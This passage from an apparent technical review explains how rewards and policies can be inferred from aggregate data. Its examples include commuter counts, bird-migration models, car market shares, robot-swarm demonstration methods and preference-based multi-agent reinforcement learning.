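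They also applied it to real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With only the time of each decision, the measure was 13.66. Adding variables that hardly predict treatment left it almost unchanged at 13.56, but adding all the recorded variables, 14 in addition to time, cut it to 5.63. Even with all those variables, the adjustments raised the share of the doctors' decisions that the model matched from 63% to 89%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the method fits the adjustments separately to each patient's stay, and large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of decisions.

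The measure doesn't limit how wrong the inferred reward might be. It also depends on trusting the experts, since it treats a doctor's mistake as missing information. In the blood-pressure example, the method could show that something unrecorded might separate a quarter of the patients from the rest, but not that this was blood pressure or that the doctors were right to act on it.

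## What can be inferred from totals over a whole population?

The observer of Alice's commute had a separate duration for each trip, but many datasets also combine different people into totals. Suppose 100 commuters live in a town with an east and a west district, and 50 are in each district on both Monday and Tuesday evening. The number who moved from east to west must equal the number who moved from west to east, but it could be any whole number from 0 (nobody moved) to 50 (everyone switched districts).

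A change in the totals narrows this down only a little. If the east has grown to 60 by Tuesday, at least 10 people have moved, but as many as 90 could have.

With K districts, the movements fill a table with K rows for the origins and K columns for the destinations. Monday's counts fix the row totals and Tuesday's fix the column totals. Both sets add up to the same population, so one of these 2K totals is redundant. That leaves

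K² − (2K − 1) = (K − 1)²

numbers free, which is 1 for two districts, 81 for ten and 9,801 for a hundred.

The free numbers matter for inferring rewards. Suppose 50 commuters start in each district and all share a taste for staying put, so each stays with probability 90%. If they were restless instead, and each stayed with probability 10%, any given Tuesday count would have exactly the same probability under both tastes. A planner who wants to close the bridge between the districts therefore can't tell from these counts whether any commuters would mind.

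### What restores the information

A counter on the bridge would settle the matter, because x is the only unknown. Ten districts would need 81 such flows, none of them deducible from the others. (Yang and colleagues had this kind of information about their Twitter users.)

Knowing how people can move may also be enough. If the districts lie along a one-way road and nobody travels more than one district a day, the number crossing each boundary equals the drop in the total population behind it.

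A disturbance also helps the learner infer the commuters' tastes. Suppose a festival draws 80 of the 100 commuters to the east on Monday. On Tuesday the east will have about 74 people if they like to stay and about 26 if they are restless. With K districts, the learner needs at least K pairs of successive days whose starting counts are different enough, and the commuters' tastes must not change in the meantime.

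### Collective graphical models

A model of movement usually makes some flows more likely than others without ruling any out. *Collective Graphical Models* (Sheldon and Dietterich, 2011) showed how to combine such a model with counts. Its main example is bird migration, where surveys estimate how many birds of a species are in each square of a map, but not which bird went where. The model assumes that every bird moves independently, with the same transition probabilities.

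Tracking the birds separately in the calculation is hopeless, since 1,000 birds in two squares already have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements. But the birds are interchangeable, so a collective graphical model keeps only the table of how many flew from each square to each other square. In the town, if each commuter moves with probability q, the probability that x people went each way is proportional to

[C(50, x) qˣ (1 − q)⁵⁰⁻ˣ]²,

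where C(50, x) is the number of ways to choose x people from 50. The most likely x is 5 if q is 10%, 25 if q is 50%, and 45 if q is 90%. The counts make the estimate more precise, but the assumed q determines where it lies.

For larger maps there are too many tables to list, so Sheldon and Dietterich sample them:

1. Start with any table that agrees with the counts.
2. Pick two origins and two destinations at random.
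3. Send δ more birds from the first origin to the first destination and from the second to the second, and δ fewer along the two crossing routes. Every count stays the same.
4. Choose δ at random, weighting each allowed value by the probability of the resulting table, and return to step 2.

Sheldon and Dietterich prove that such moves, with an extra kind for squares nobody surveyed, can reach every table that fits the counts. A single step can redirect thousands of birds, and the time it takes doesn't depend on population size. In a test with two locations and three time steps, the time for an exact calculation grew with the cube of the population, while the sampler's time fell slightly.

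*Approximate Inference in Collective Graphical Models* (Sheldon, Sun and colleagues, 2013) proved that exact inference is NP-hard even when the links between the variables form a tree, so a fast exact method for all such models probably doesn't exist. The paper's approximation reduced the computation by two orders of magnitude. Sun, Sheldon and Kumar developed a still faster method in *Message Passing for Collective Graphical Models* and used it to reconstruct the spring migration of the eastern wood-pewee over 22 weeks on a map of 375 squares. They fixed the movement model in advance, so the routes they reconstructed partly reflect that assumption.

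These approximations let the number of birds on a route be a fraction. When the numbers are small, the resulting counts may not add up to the population. *Non-approximate Inference for Collective Graphical Models on Path Graphs* (2021) therefore avoids the approximation for a series of counts over time. One source of such data is Japan's mobile phone network, whose hourly head counts for each square of a grid are sold to disaster and city planners. *Inference with Aggregate Data* (2020) connects the problem with optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

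Bird researchers have since begun using observed flows. BirdFlow infers movements from weekly maps of where each species is. Tuning it originally required detailed tracking data, which is lacking for most species. The 2025 preprint *Population-level migration modeling of North America’s birds through data integration with BirdFlow* introduces a way to tune it with any available mix of GPS tracks, recovered leg bands and radio signals. The researchers released 153 models and found that the simulated routes resembled real ones in straightness, speed and number of stopovers. Using settings from related species also improved predictions for species with no tracks of their own.

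### Learning from chance fluctuations

Sheldon and Dietterich left open the question of when counts alone can reveal how individuals behave. *Consistently Estimating Markov Chains with Noisy Aggregate Data* (Bernstein and Sheldon, 2016) partly answers it by showing that a long enough series of counts can reveal individual behavior even if the average shares never change.

The information comes from chance fluctuations. Some evening, 55 commuters will happen to be in the east. If each stays with probability 90%, the next evening's count will average 54, but if each stays with probability 10%, it will average 46. The covariance between successive counts measures this tendency. For N people and any two districts i and j, it equals

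N × [P(i today and j tomorrow) − P(i) P(j)].

For the east on both days, this is 100 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 20 for the commuters who like to stay and −20 for the restless ones. The average counts give P(i) and P(j), so the learner can solve for the movement probabilities.

Since the 1950s, economists had studied a related method that uses least squares to predict each day's counts from the previous day's. It works if the counts are exact, but counting errors bias its estimates. Bernstein and Sheldon use only the average counts and the covariance between days, so errors that are independent from day to day average out. They prove that their estimator's squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations.

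The result requires everyone to move independently with the same unchanging probabilities. A storm that keeps people at home, or a habit of avoiding yesterday's crowded district, would introduce other correlations. The fluctuations are also small in a large population relative to its size. Their standard deviation is 5% of the population for the town's 100 commuters, but only 0.05% for a million. In the infinite population of a mean-field game, the fluctuations disappear, so they can't be used for inference.

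### Market shares

Shares are much more informative when everybody faces the same one-off choice. Suppose 50% of commuters take the tram, 30% take the bus and 20% take neither. Each commuter gives every option a common value v plus a personal liking that nobody else can see, and picks the highest total. If the personal likings are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the share choosing option j is

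exp(vⱼ) / Σ exp(v),

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the *logit* model. Setting the value of "neither" to zero gives

v(tram) = ln(0.5/0.2) = ln 2.5 = 0.92,

v(bus) = ln(0.3/0.2) = ln 1.5 = 0.41.

Individual records aren't needed here, because each commuter's choice probabilities equal the population's shares. That wasn't true in the two districts, because a commuter's chance of ending up in the east depended on where they started.

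The values are relative to "neither" and to the typical size of the personal likings. They also depend on the commuters being alike. If the tram closes, the model predicts that the bus and "neither" will keep their ratio of 30 to 20, so 60% will take the bus. But the same shares could come from a population in which 80% always use public transport and 20% never do, in which case 80% will take the bus.

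Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes dealt with varied tastes in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), using American car sales. Their method starts with a guess about how much buyers differ, for example in how much they care about size. It simulates a crowd of such buyers and adjusts each car's average value until the simulated shares match the real ones. At each round, the adjustment is

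new v = old v + ln(actual share) − ln(simulated share).

If a product has 50% of the real market but 40% of the simulated one, its estimated value rises by ln(50/40), or about 0.22. The learner then compares these values across many car models and years, in which buyers had different cars to choose from, and revises its guess about buyers' tastes.

Good qualities missing from the data can also make buyers look as if they hardly care about price, because a car that has them can be expensive and still sell well. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes therefore looked for price differences that this hidden quality didn't cause. One source was the features of rival cars, since a maker facing close rivals has to charge less. This works only if those features are unrelated to the car's hidden quality, which sales figures alone can't establish.

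### When today's choice affects tomorrow

In their 2026 review, Rawat and Rust trace the connection between these models and inverse reinforcement learning. In 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. The extension replaces v with Q(s, a), the expected total from choosing action a in state s, including everything that follows. The resulting choice probabilities are the same as in maximum causal entropy. Economists explain them by assuming that the commuter always takes the best option, given preferences the observer can't see, whereas in the entropy model the commuter deliberately randomises.

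In a sequence of choices, the tram's 0.92 is a difference between totals that include discounted future rewards. Suppose taking the tram today includes a voucher that makes tomorrow's trip worth 0.5 more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the voucher accounts for 0.45 of the 0.92 and today's ride for 0.47. With a discount factor of 0.5, the ride accounts for 0.67. So to recover the rewards, the learner needs the discount factor, the transition probabilities and a known reward for one action in each state.

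A good fit can't replace these assumptions. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each choice's probability always reproduces the behaviour perfectly. For the commuters, this gives −0.69 for the tram, −1.20 for the bus and −1.61 for neither. The expected total in every state, including the personal likings, is then zero, so the future never affects a choice. The model fits today's shares without giving the voucher any role, so it would wrongly predict that abolishing the voucher changes nothing.

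If the assumptions are sound, a method that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993 can recover differences in Q from choice probabilities, and then rewards from those differences, without solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) brought this approach into machine learning.

But the method requires the choice probabilities in each state. The tram company would have to count the choices of commuters with vouchers separately from those of commuters without them, because a single overall share would combine the two groups. With ten districts, there are 90 independent probabilities of moving from one district to another, while a day's head count supplies nine independent numbers. The dynamic estimators that Rawat and Rust describe use individual trajectories.

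### Which averages to keep

Someone who still has individual records can choose which totals to compute from them. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studies how this choice affects predictions of reward in a large population. The learner sees the rewards, so this is not an inverse problem, but it shows what different averages leave out.

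The simulated delivery network has five origins, five destinations and two layers of four depots between them. Each shipment has a fixed origin and destination, and its sender picks one depot in each layer. That makes 25 × 16 = 400 combinations of journey and route. The reward depends on congestion, which depends only on the load on each of the network's 56 links, so 56 numbers can replace the full distribution over the 400 combinations.

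Each training example gave one shipment's route and reward, along with a random sample of other shipments. Makkar and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,000 to 200,000 and the size of the sample from 1 to 1,024. They compared six reward models:

| Model | What it receives about the population |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | Nothing |
| Raw average | Average of 26 basic entries describing each sampled shipment |
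| Learned representation | Average of 56 features that the model learns to compute for each sampled shipment |
| Full distribution | Share of the sample in each of the 400 combinations |
| Sampled link loads | The 56 loads, estimated from the sample |
| Exact link loads | The 56 true loads |

The raw average contains the share of shipments from each origin, the share to each destination and the loads on the 16 links between the depot layers, but not the loads on the other 40 links. Suppose half the shipments start at each of two origins and half pass through each of two depots. Each origin might send everything to a different depot, or split its shipments evenly between the two. As in the two-district problem, the averages are the same in both cases, though the first pattern puts all the traffic on two links and the second spreads it over four.

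The learned model avoids the problem by processing each shipment before averaging, so it can record which origin went with which depot. With the most data, the two models given link loads did best and were about equal, followed by the learned model, the raw average, and the single-agent model. The order was the same for errors in predicted reward and for the exploitability of the policies computed from those predictions.

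The full distribution did worse on average than the learned representation, although it contains all the information the other models use. Its model had to learn from a noisy list of 400 shares that did not show which routes had a link in common. Makkar and colleagues gave the two models almost the same number of parameters (37,297 and 37,209) and the same training budget, and they accept that a different design or longer training could change the result.

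For games with several steps, they also prove a bound on exploitability. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows, but another shrinks only as the sample of other agents grows, so more runs can't make up for a small sample in this guarantee. The full learning algorithm behind the bound is too slow to run, so the experiment tested only the reward models, in a single-step game. In longer games, even a perfect summary of the present may not be enough to determine an action's value, because two populations can put the same loads on every link at one step and different loads at the next.

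## How can one person show a whole group what to do?

A city can count commuters who are already travelling, but someone who wants twenty robots to do something new has nothing to record until a policy can produce the behaviour, and by then nobody needs to imitate it. Kraus and Kuckling (2026) call this a bootstrapping paradox in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*. Most researchers have avoided the problem by taking demonstrations from policies that already worked, such as the hand-written rules of Šošić and colleagues' particles.

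A person could produce demonstrations by steering the robots, but only a few at a time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) gives an early rule of thumb that the number of robots one person can handle is the time a robot can work alone divided by the time it then needs from the person. If each robot runs for 40 seconds after 5 seconds of attention, the rule gives eight robots, which is about where early user studies found diminishing returns. The number varies so much with the task that *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes a universal limit as impractical.

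Demonstration is a bad case for this rule because a robot under joystick control can't work alone. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies in a US military research programme showed that one person could supervise 100 robots, though the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. But those robots already had software for their tasks. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tried to steer three small robots at once with two game controllers. They often attended to only one or two of the robots, and sometimes laid the controllers flat and worked the sticks with both hands. There may never be a joint trajectory from a human expert for a group of dozens.

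### Commanding the group as a whole

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when each gets a separate command, but not when many robots share one command. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) argues for commands that stay the same whatever the size of the group, since robots can fail or join during a mission. An operator might place a beacon that changes the behaviour of any robot entering its range, assign a task to a subgroup, make a gesture or describe a target pattern in words.

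*Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) lets a person direct 16 small robots as if they were a pool of liquid. The outline of the person's hand marks the area for the robots to fill. Opening the hand makes the liquid runny, so the group flows around obstacles. Closing it makes the liquid thick, so the robots pack together and can push things.

In simulations with a scripted path in place of a person, the runny setting got every robot past the obstacles in 49 of 50 trials but pushed an object to its goal in only 18. The thick setting got every robot past in 35 trials and pushed the object to its goal in all 50. Next, 17 people tried a virtual reality task that needed both abilities. All 17 finished within two minutes, but only 8 did when each robot followed one joint of the hand. The joint-following method had fixed settings, so part of the improvement may come from simply being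 able to adjust a setting. Eguchi and colleagues expect the operator's effort to stay the same in larger groups, but they tested only groups of 16 robots.

Recording robots under this kind of command would give complete joint trajectories, but the person chooses only the group's area and softness. The controller chooses each robot's path, so a learner that inferred a reward from those paths would partly be recovering the controller's rules.

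### Showing the finished pattern

In *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023), the user shows only where the robots should end up. The user draws an arena in a program called Orchestra (shown in the paper's supplement) and places 20 robots in it. Five of these pictures define a mission, such as gathering on a black circle or spreading out while avoiding three forbidden areas.

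Their method, Demo-Cho, turns each picture into features. A robot at distance x from a landmark scores

10^(−2x/d),

where d is the diameter of the arena. The score is 1 at the landmark, 0.1 half a diameter away and 0.01 a full diameter away. The landmarks are the coloured regions and each robot's nearest neighbour. Demo-Cho sorts the scores for each landmark, so the first entry always belongs to the nearest robot, whichever robot that is. It then applies Abbeel and Ng's method to the final positions, with a search for good control software in place of computing the best policy.

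In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well in all four missions as two methods that were given the true objective, though it used 50 times as many simulated runs. All three did worse on real robots, but Demo-Cho still matched or beat the other two. Two of the missions rewarded speed, which a picture of the robots' final positions can't show. Demo-Cho may have done well on them because a robot that arrives early is more likely to be in place at the end.

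The learned rewards were sometimes strange. In the mission with forbidden areas, the weights gave a higher reward when a robot was close to each forbidden area, where one would expect a penalty. This is probably because a well-spread group always has some robots near those areas. The reward worked in that arena, but on another map it might draw robots into the forbidden areas.

A pattern also gives little information about what each robot should do. Suppose the pictures show ten robots spread evenly over five zones, two in each. There are 113,400 ways to assign the robots to zones, and each robot can take many routes. All of these produce the same picture, just as many different movements between two districts produce the same head counts. If two robots are already in each zone, the group meets the target by standing still, but it also does so if the pairs in zones 1 and 2 swap places by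 driving at each other through the same doorway.

Extra features can rule out some of these possibilities. A feature for the distance to the nearest neighbour, as in Demo-Cho, can exclude patterns in which the two robots in a zone touch, but it still allows collisions on the way there. Counting near misses at every step would penalise those too, but the weight of that count can't be learned from a picture of the finish, so the designer has to choose it or somebody has to demonstrate the whole movement. Neither feature determines which robot goes where, which matters if the robots differ, for example if only one of them carries a camera.

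The choice of features also determines which differences the learner ignores. Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems*, trained three simulated drones to match experts' distances from each other and from fixed objects. The learners reproduced the behaviour well, but often in different places from the experts, because the features contained distances, not positions. The experts were trained policies, so this method still depends on behaviour that already exists.

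### Demonstrating the whole movement

Kraus and Kuckling's tool records a person directing the group from start to finish. The user clicks on robots and tells them to stop, wander, approach a point, leave a point or spread out, and the tool drives them. The user can also place beacons.

At every step, 23 numbers describe the group: its average speed, its average distance from its own centre, the time since a robot last visited each of 16 tiles, and five measures of travel between black and white patches on the floor. As in MA-GAIL, the learner earns reward when a discriminator mistakes its behaviour for a demonstration. Here the discriminator receives these numbers and one robot's action. Every robot runs the same policy, using only its own sensors.

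Kraus and Kuckling tried six simple missions with three robots. For each mission, a person gave five demonstrations of 51 seconds. For comparison, they also took demonstrations from policies trained on a known reward. The person did about as well as the trained policies in most missions and much better at foraging, which meant carrying virtual items between two patches. The person usually scored over 150 there, while no run of a trained policy reached 100. The imitators did less well:

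| Mission | Imitating a person | Imitating a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | As good as the demonstrations | As good as the demonstrations |
| Drive at full speed | Better than the demonstrations | As good as the demonstrations |
| Drive at 0.1 m/s | Worse than an untrained policy | Worse than an untrained policy |
| Gather | Better than an untrained policy, worse than the demonstrations | Close to the demonstrations |
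| Disperse | Slightly better than an untrained policy | Slightly better than an untrained policy |
| Forage | Fast random wandering | Fast random wandering |

Some of these results have simple explanations. The person gathered the robots quickly and then left them standing, so most of each recording showed a motionless group, which the learner mainly copied. In the dispersal mission, the robots could detect each other only within 2 metres and had no reason to move farther apart than that, whereas the person could see the whole arena. In foraging, the learner's trips between patches were so unlike the person's that the discriminator could always distinguish them, so small improvements brought no reward. Kraus and Kuckling don't know why the robots failed to hold a steady speed. The learner succeeded at full speed but did not fully imitate the person, since it steered away from walls where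 the person's robots had stopped to turn.

They then tested every mission on real robots except foraging, which needed floor sensors the robots lacked. The behaviours were still recognisable, apart from one dispersal policy that had learned to gather. None of the 23 numbers records a collision, and the simulated robots could bump into each other freely. On the real robots, a safety layer overrode the policy before a collision and turned the robot on the spot. This slowed the fast robots and kept the gathering ones farther apart, though it happened to improve the scores for steady speed. Adding a collision count to the features would help only if the demonstrations also avoided collisions, because the learner tries to match whatever the demonstrations contain.

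### Steering one robot at a time

Mattson and colleagues solved this by giving up joint control. In round-robin behaviour cloning, or R2BC, the person steers one robot through a whole run while the others follow their current policies, which are useless at first. The person then steers the next robot, and so on around the group. The program records only what the steered robot observed and did. At regular intervals, it retrains each robot by behaviour cloning on that robot's own recordings.

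In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, with a program playing the human demonstrator, R2BC matched or beat cloning from well-coordinated joint demonstrations. Mattson and colleagues think the clumsy teammates help because they get in the way and force the demonstrator to show how to recover. Recordings of a well-coordinated team seldom show this. Versions in which the other robots stood still or moved at random were unreliable.

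The researchers also gave 240 demonstrations of each kind for each of two tasks and tested the results on three real robots. Robots trained with R2BC got 3.25 times the reward of robots cloned from joint demonstrations, which one person gave with two controllers, when driving to separate goals, and 5.9 times the reward when pushing a block together. The tests used only five starting layouts, and the difference on the separate-goals task was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It became significant when a supervisor could take over a stuck robot for three seconds, once or twice in a run.

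The 240 demonstrations included 80 for each robot. At that rate, 20 robots would need 1,600 demonstrations, unless identical robots shared theirs. Demonstrations can also conflict, because R2BC trains on early ones, recorded beside incompetent teammates, together with later ones, recorded beside competent teammates, and the right action may differ between the two. Mattson and colleagues have no proof that the process converges.

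### Separate lessons that clash

Demonstrating each robot's job with no other robots present would be even easier, and the recordings could serve a team of any size. But actions that work well alone can clash. *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two agents that must swap places around a danger zone, with two paths available. Either path works for an agent on its own, but if both agents copy recordings that use the two paths equally often, they meet head-on half the time.

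Their method, PegMARL, filters the demonstrations as it learns from them. Each agent receives

r − η D′ log(1 − D),

where r is the environment's reward for the team and the rest is a bonus for copying. D is the estimated probability that the agent's action came from its demonstration. D′ is the same estimate for the action together with its result, and η sets the size of the bonus. Suppose an agent moves right, as it usually does in the recording, so D is 0.9. If the next square is free, D′ might also be 0.9, and the bonus is 2.1η. If another agent is blocking the square, the agent stays where it is, which never happened in the recording. D′ might then be 0.1, and the bonus falls to 0.23η.

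This filter detects a clash only if the clash changes what happens to the agent itself. An agent that occupies a square another agent needs can still earn the full bonus, so the team reward has to discourage that. In one test, an agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for its partner, then step aside to let the partner through. The individual demonstrations showed only how to reach the switch and the goal, so the agents had to learn the rest from the team reward.

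In another test, agents had to reach opposite corners of a grid without stepping into lava or hitting each other. Agents trained by pure imitation collided often, while PegMARL learned the task even from demonstrations that earned about half the reward of the best ones. A similar method without D′ learned more slowly as the number of agents grew. All these demonstrations came from policies trained on one agent's task, not from people. Someone also has to supply the team reward, either as a formula or by judging the finished run. The researchers expect difficulty with tasks that require constant teamwork, such as lifting an object together.

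### Recording a team of people

Another option is to record people lifting things together. For *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded about 50 hours of people working together without robots. Each person wore a headset with six cameras, a motion sensor and a radio tag for measuring distances. The robots carry the same headset, so what they observe resembles the recordings.

Software aligns the recordings in time and works out where people were relative to each other and who held what. It also converts hand movements into targets for a robot's grippers. A "teacher" model learns from this full reconstruction and then trains a "student" model that receives only what a robot would have: its own observations, its instructions and short messages from its neighbours.

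Liu and colleagues tested the student on three tasks. Three robots passed laundry along and put it into baskets. Two robots loaded a box onto a cart and a third took it away. In the last task, robots carried a flexible bundle of wires together. These are the success rates over 30 trials of each task:

| Training data | Laundry | Box | Wires | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 33% | 20% | 13% | 22% |
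| Robot data and half the human recordings | 63% | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| Robot data and all the human recordings | 80% | 73% | 63% | 72% |

The robots also did better than a single central model, which received every robot's view and averaged 59%. But the robot data included demonstrations in which people operated several robots jointly by remote control, so the human recordings supplement joint demonstrations rather than replace them. The headsets don't measure touch or force, so the recordings can't show directly how hard anyone pulled on the wires. The method also needs a person for every role in the recorded task. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly with three robots, and it is still unknown whether teamwork learned from a few people would carry over to a group of thirty.

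## What can a group learn from one judgement of its joint performance?

Someone who can't steer twenty robots at once may still be able to watch two recordings of them and say which went better. Such a judgement is a very small piece of aggregate guidance, because it has only two possible answers however many agents and steps the recordings contain. The learner has to work out whose actions made the difference.

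### A model of comparisons

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(ζ) is the total reward of run ζ under the judge's reward function, the probability that the judge prefers ζ₁ to ζ₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[R(ζ₁) − R(ζ₂)])).

This gives 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if the first run's total is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable. Developers use the same model to fine-tune chatbots, with pairs of answers in place of pairs of runs.

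For a group, the total is a sum over agents as well as steps:

R(ζ) = Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the joint action at step t. Only the difference between two totals affects the judgement. If the learner adds 1 to one agent's reward at every step and subtracts 1 from another's, it explains the judgements equally well. As in a quantal response equilibrium, the size of the difference comes from inconsistent choices, here the judge's. A score for each run gives the size directly, provided that the judge scores consistently.

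### Who deserves the credit?

Suppose one robot loads parcels, another delivers them, and a supervisor scores each run as a whole. When both robots are careful the score is 10, and when both are careless it is 4. The loader's care might account for all 6 points, or each robot's care might account for 3. More runs of these two kinds won't show which is right, because the robots are always careful or careless together. Splitting the 6 points between them is a *credit assignment* problem, which means working out how much each agent or step contributed to a shared result.

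| | Deliverer careful | Deliverer careless |
|---|---|---|
| Loader careful | 10 | ? |
| Loader careless | 7 | 4 |

Now suppose that in one run only the loader is careless, and the score is 7. If contributions add up, the loader's care is worth 3 and the deliverer's is worth the other 3, so the missing score must also be 7.

But contributions can interact. If careful loading is pointless when the deliverer drops the parcels, the missing score might be 4. The loader's care is then worth 3 if the deliverer is careful and nothing otherwise, while the deliverer's care is worth 6 if the loader is careful and 3 otherwise. No single split is correct in this case, though there are conventions for choosing one. The Shapley value, for example, averages each robot's contribution over the orders in which the robots could become careful, and gives the loader 1.5 and the deliverer 4.5.

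With ten robots, eleven well-chosen group scores determine each robot's contribution if the contributions are additive. If the robots can interact in arbitrary ways, there are 1,024 combinations of robots to score.

### Runs in which one agent deviates

The run that scored 7 was useful because only one robot had changed its behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a learner needs runs like this to find a Nash equilibrium. Their theory requires each agent's own preference for every pair of runs, which is more than a team verdict provides.

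With a single agent, comparisons that cover the best policy are enough to learn a good one. To show that this fails in games, they use two small games in which player A wants a high payoff and player B wants a low one:

| | Game 1, B left | Game 1, B right | Game 2, B left | Game 2, B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A down | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is up and left in Game 1, and down and right in Game 2. Suppose the data contain only these two joint actions. Both have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so a comparison between them is equally likely to favor either one, and the learner can't tell which game it is in. Whatever policies it chooses, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.5 in one of the games. One recorded payoff for up and right, which differs from each equilibrium in only one player's action, would be enough to identify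 the game.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that data are enough if they cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. Their algorithm finds the range of rewards that fit the comparisons. For each joint policy, it then compares the most each agent might get by deviating with the least that agent might get by complying, and it chooses the policy with the smallest gap. The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and the algorithm is too slow to use in practice.

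This requirement is weaker than knowing each member's contribution. If neither robot can raise the score above 10 by becoming careless alone, then being careful together is an equilibrium, even if their contributions interact. In a larger group, though, several robots might score higher by changing at once, and testing single deviations wouldn't reveal this. Cloned demonstrations had a similar weakness, since records of an equilibrium didn't show how to respond to a deviation.

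Real judgements also contain mistakes, and sometimes sabotage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the data in any way. If the original data covered all the relevant policies well, the bound on what agents could gain by deviating grows roughly in proportion to ε. If the data covered only an equilibrium and its single-agent deviations, the bound grows with √ε, so halving it requires cutting the altered share to a quarter. The algorithms that achieve these two bounds are impractically slow. A faster one finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by deciding to ignore a mediator's recommendation before hearing it.

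### Testing the theory

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained expert agents, kept less-trained versions as "rookies", and generated the preferences from the true rewards. They varied the mixture of runs while keeping the total number fixed. In the Spread task, agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only where the other should go. The third task is a kitchen game for two cooks. Higher scores are better:

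| Runs in the data | Spread | Reference | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3 |
| ¾ experts, ¼ random agents | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35 |
| ½ experts, ¼ experts with one rookie, ¼ random agents | −21.0 | −18.8 | 222 |
| Equal parts of these three and all-rookie teams | −21.2 | −18.9 | 239 |

The kitchen results support the theory best, because replacing some expert runs with runs that included one rookie raised the score from 35 to 222. In Reference, random runs were enough. Experts-only data may have failed there simply because the runs were too alike to compare usefully. In a fourth task, a chase that needs precise movement, the share of expert runs mattered more than variety. All four tasks were cooperative and the researchers measured team reward, so they didn't directly test whether the policies were close to equilibrium.

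The learner also has to divide credit between steps. Comparisons of whole runs allow it to put all the reward on a few steps, which makes the reward hard to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised sudden changes in reward between steps, which helped in two of the four tasks. A penalty for straying from the recorded actions mattered more, and without it the kitchen score was zero.

The method did not work well with larger groups. In Spread, it scored −31.1 per agent with four agents, far better than the −50.8 scored by agents acting at random. With seven agents, it scored −25.5, worse than the −23.6 scored by random agents.

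### Team comparisons without a reward model

Zhang and colleagues first fitted a reward function and then trained policies on it, so any error in the reward carried over to the policies. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combined the two stages, using only judgements of which team run was better. They rely on the fact that long-term values determine rewards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

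Here Q(s, a) is the team's expected total after joint action a in state s, and V is the value of a state. The O-MAPL method substitutes the right-hand side for the reward in the comparison model and adjusts Q to fit the judgements. The team's Q is a weighted sum of one value per agent, each based on that agent's own observation and action.

The agents then imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp([Q − V]/β), where β controls how strongly they favour better joint actions. All the agents' actions at a given moment get the same weight. If the only recordings show both robots careful or both careless, O-MAPL teaches both to be careful, whether or not the loader's care helped. It can produce good team behaviour without working out which agents' actions helped, but it will also teach any useless habit that good teams share.

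A sum with fixed weights can't represent the interaction between loading and delivery. The version that Bui and colleagues tested can, because its weights depend on all the agents' observations and actions.

They tested O-MAPL on 19 battle tasks from the video game StarCraft II, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. No human-labelled comparisons existed for groups of agents, so the labels came either from a rule that preferred runs by better-trained teams or from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. These are the average win rates over the 19 tasks:

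| Method | Labels from the rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns separately from the comparisons | 23% | 27% |
| Reward function first, then policies | 24% | 30% |
| Cloning the preferred runs | 26% | 30% |
| Agents' values added with equal weights | 32% | 36% |
| O-MAPL | 35% | 38% |

Most of the improvement over separate learning came from adding the agents' values together, and the adjustable weights contributed about 3 percentage points. GPT-4o's labels may have worked better because it judged the runs themselves, whereas the rule would rank a good team's run higher even if that run went badly.

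### Asking a language model about each agent

When one agent helps and another does harm, it can be hard to tell whether the team is better off. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, avoid this by having a language model rank pairs of states from each agent's point of view. They prompt it to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. In the parcel example, this means judging the loader by the difference between 10 and 7, with the deliverer careful in both cases.

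The learner fits a score for each state to the language model's rankings of pairs of states, and rewards an agent with the new state's score minus the old state's score. If the language model ranks the same pair differently when asked again, the two scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero, so uncertain judgements do little harm.

Lin and colleagues used between 1,000 and 4,400 state pairs per task. In one task, two agents must press two switches to open a door. In another, one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach the injured. With GPT-4o's rankings, both pairs of agents reached the best possible return within 250,000 training steps, sooner than standard methods that learned from the sparse team reward, although two of those methods improved a few hundred thousand steps later. Rankings from a much smaller language model did not produce a useful policy in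 the switch task.

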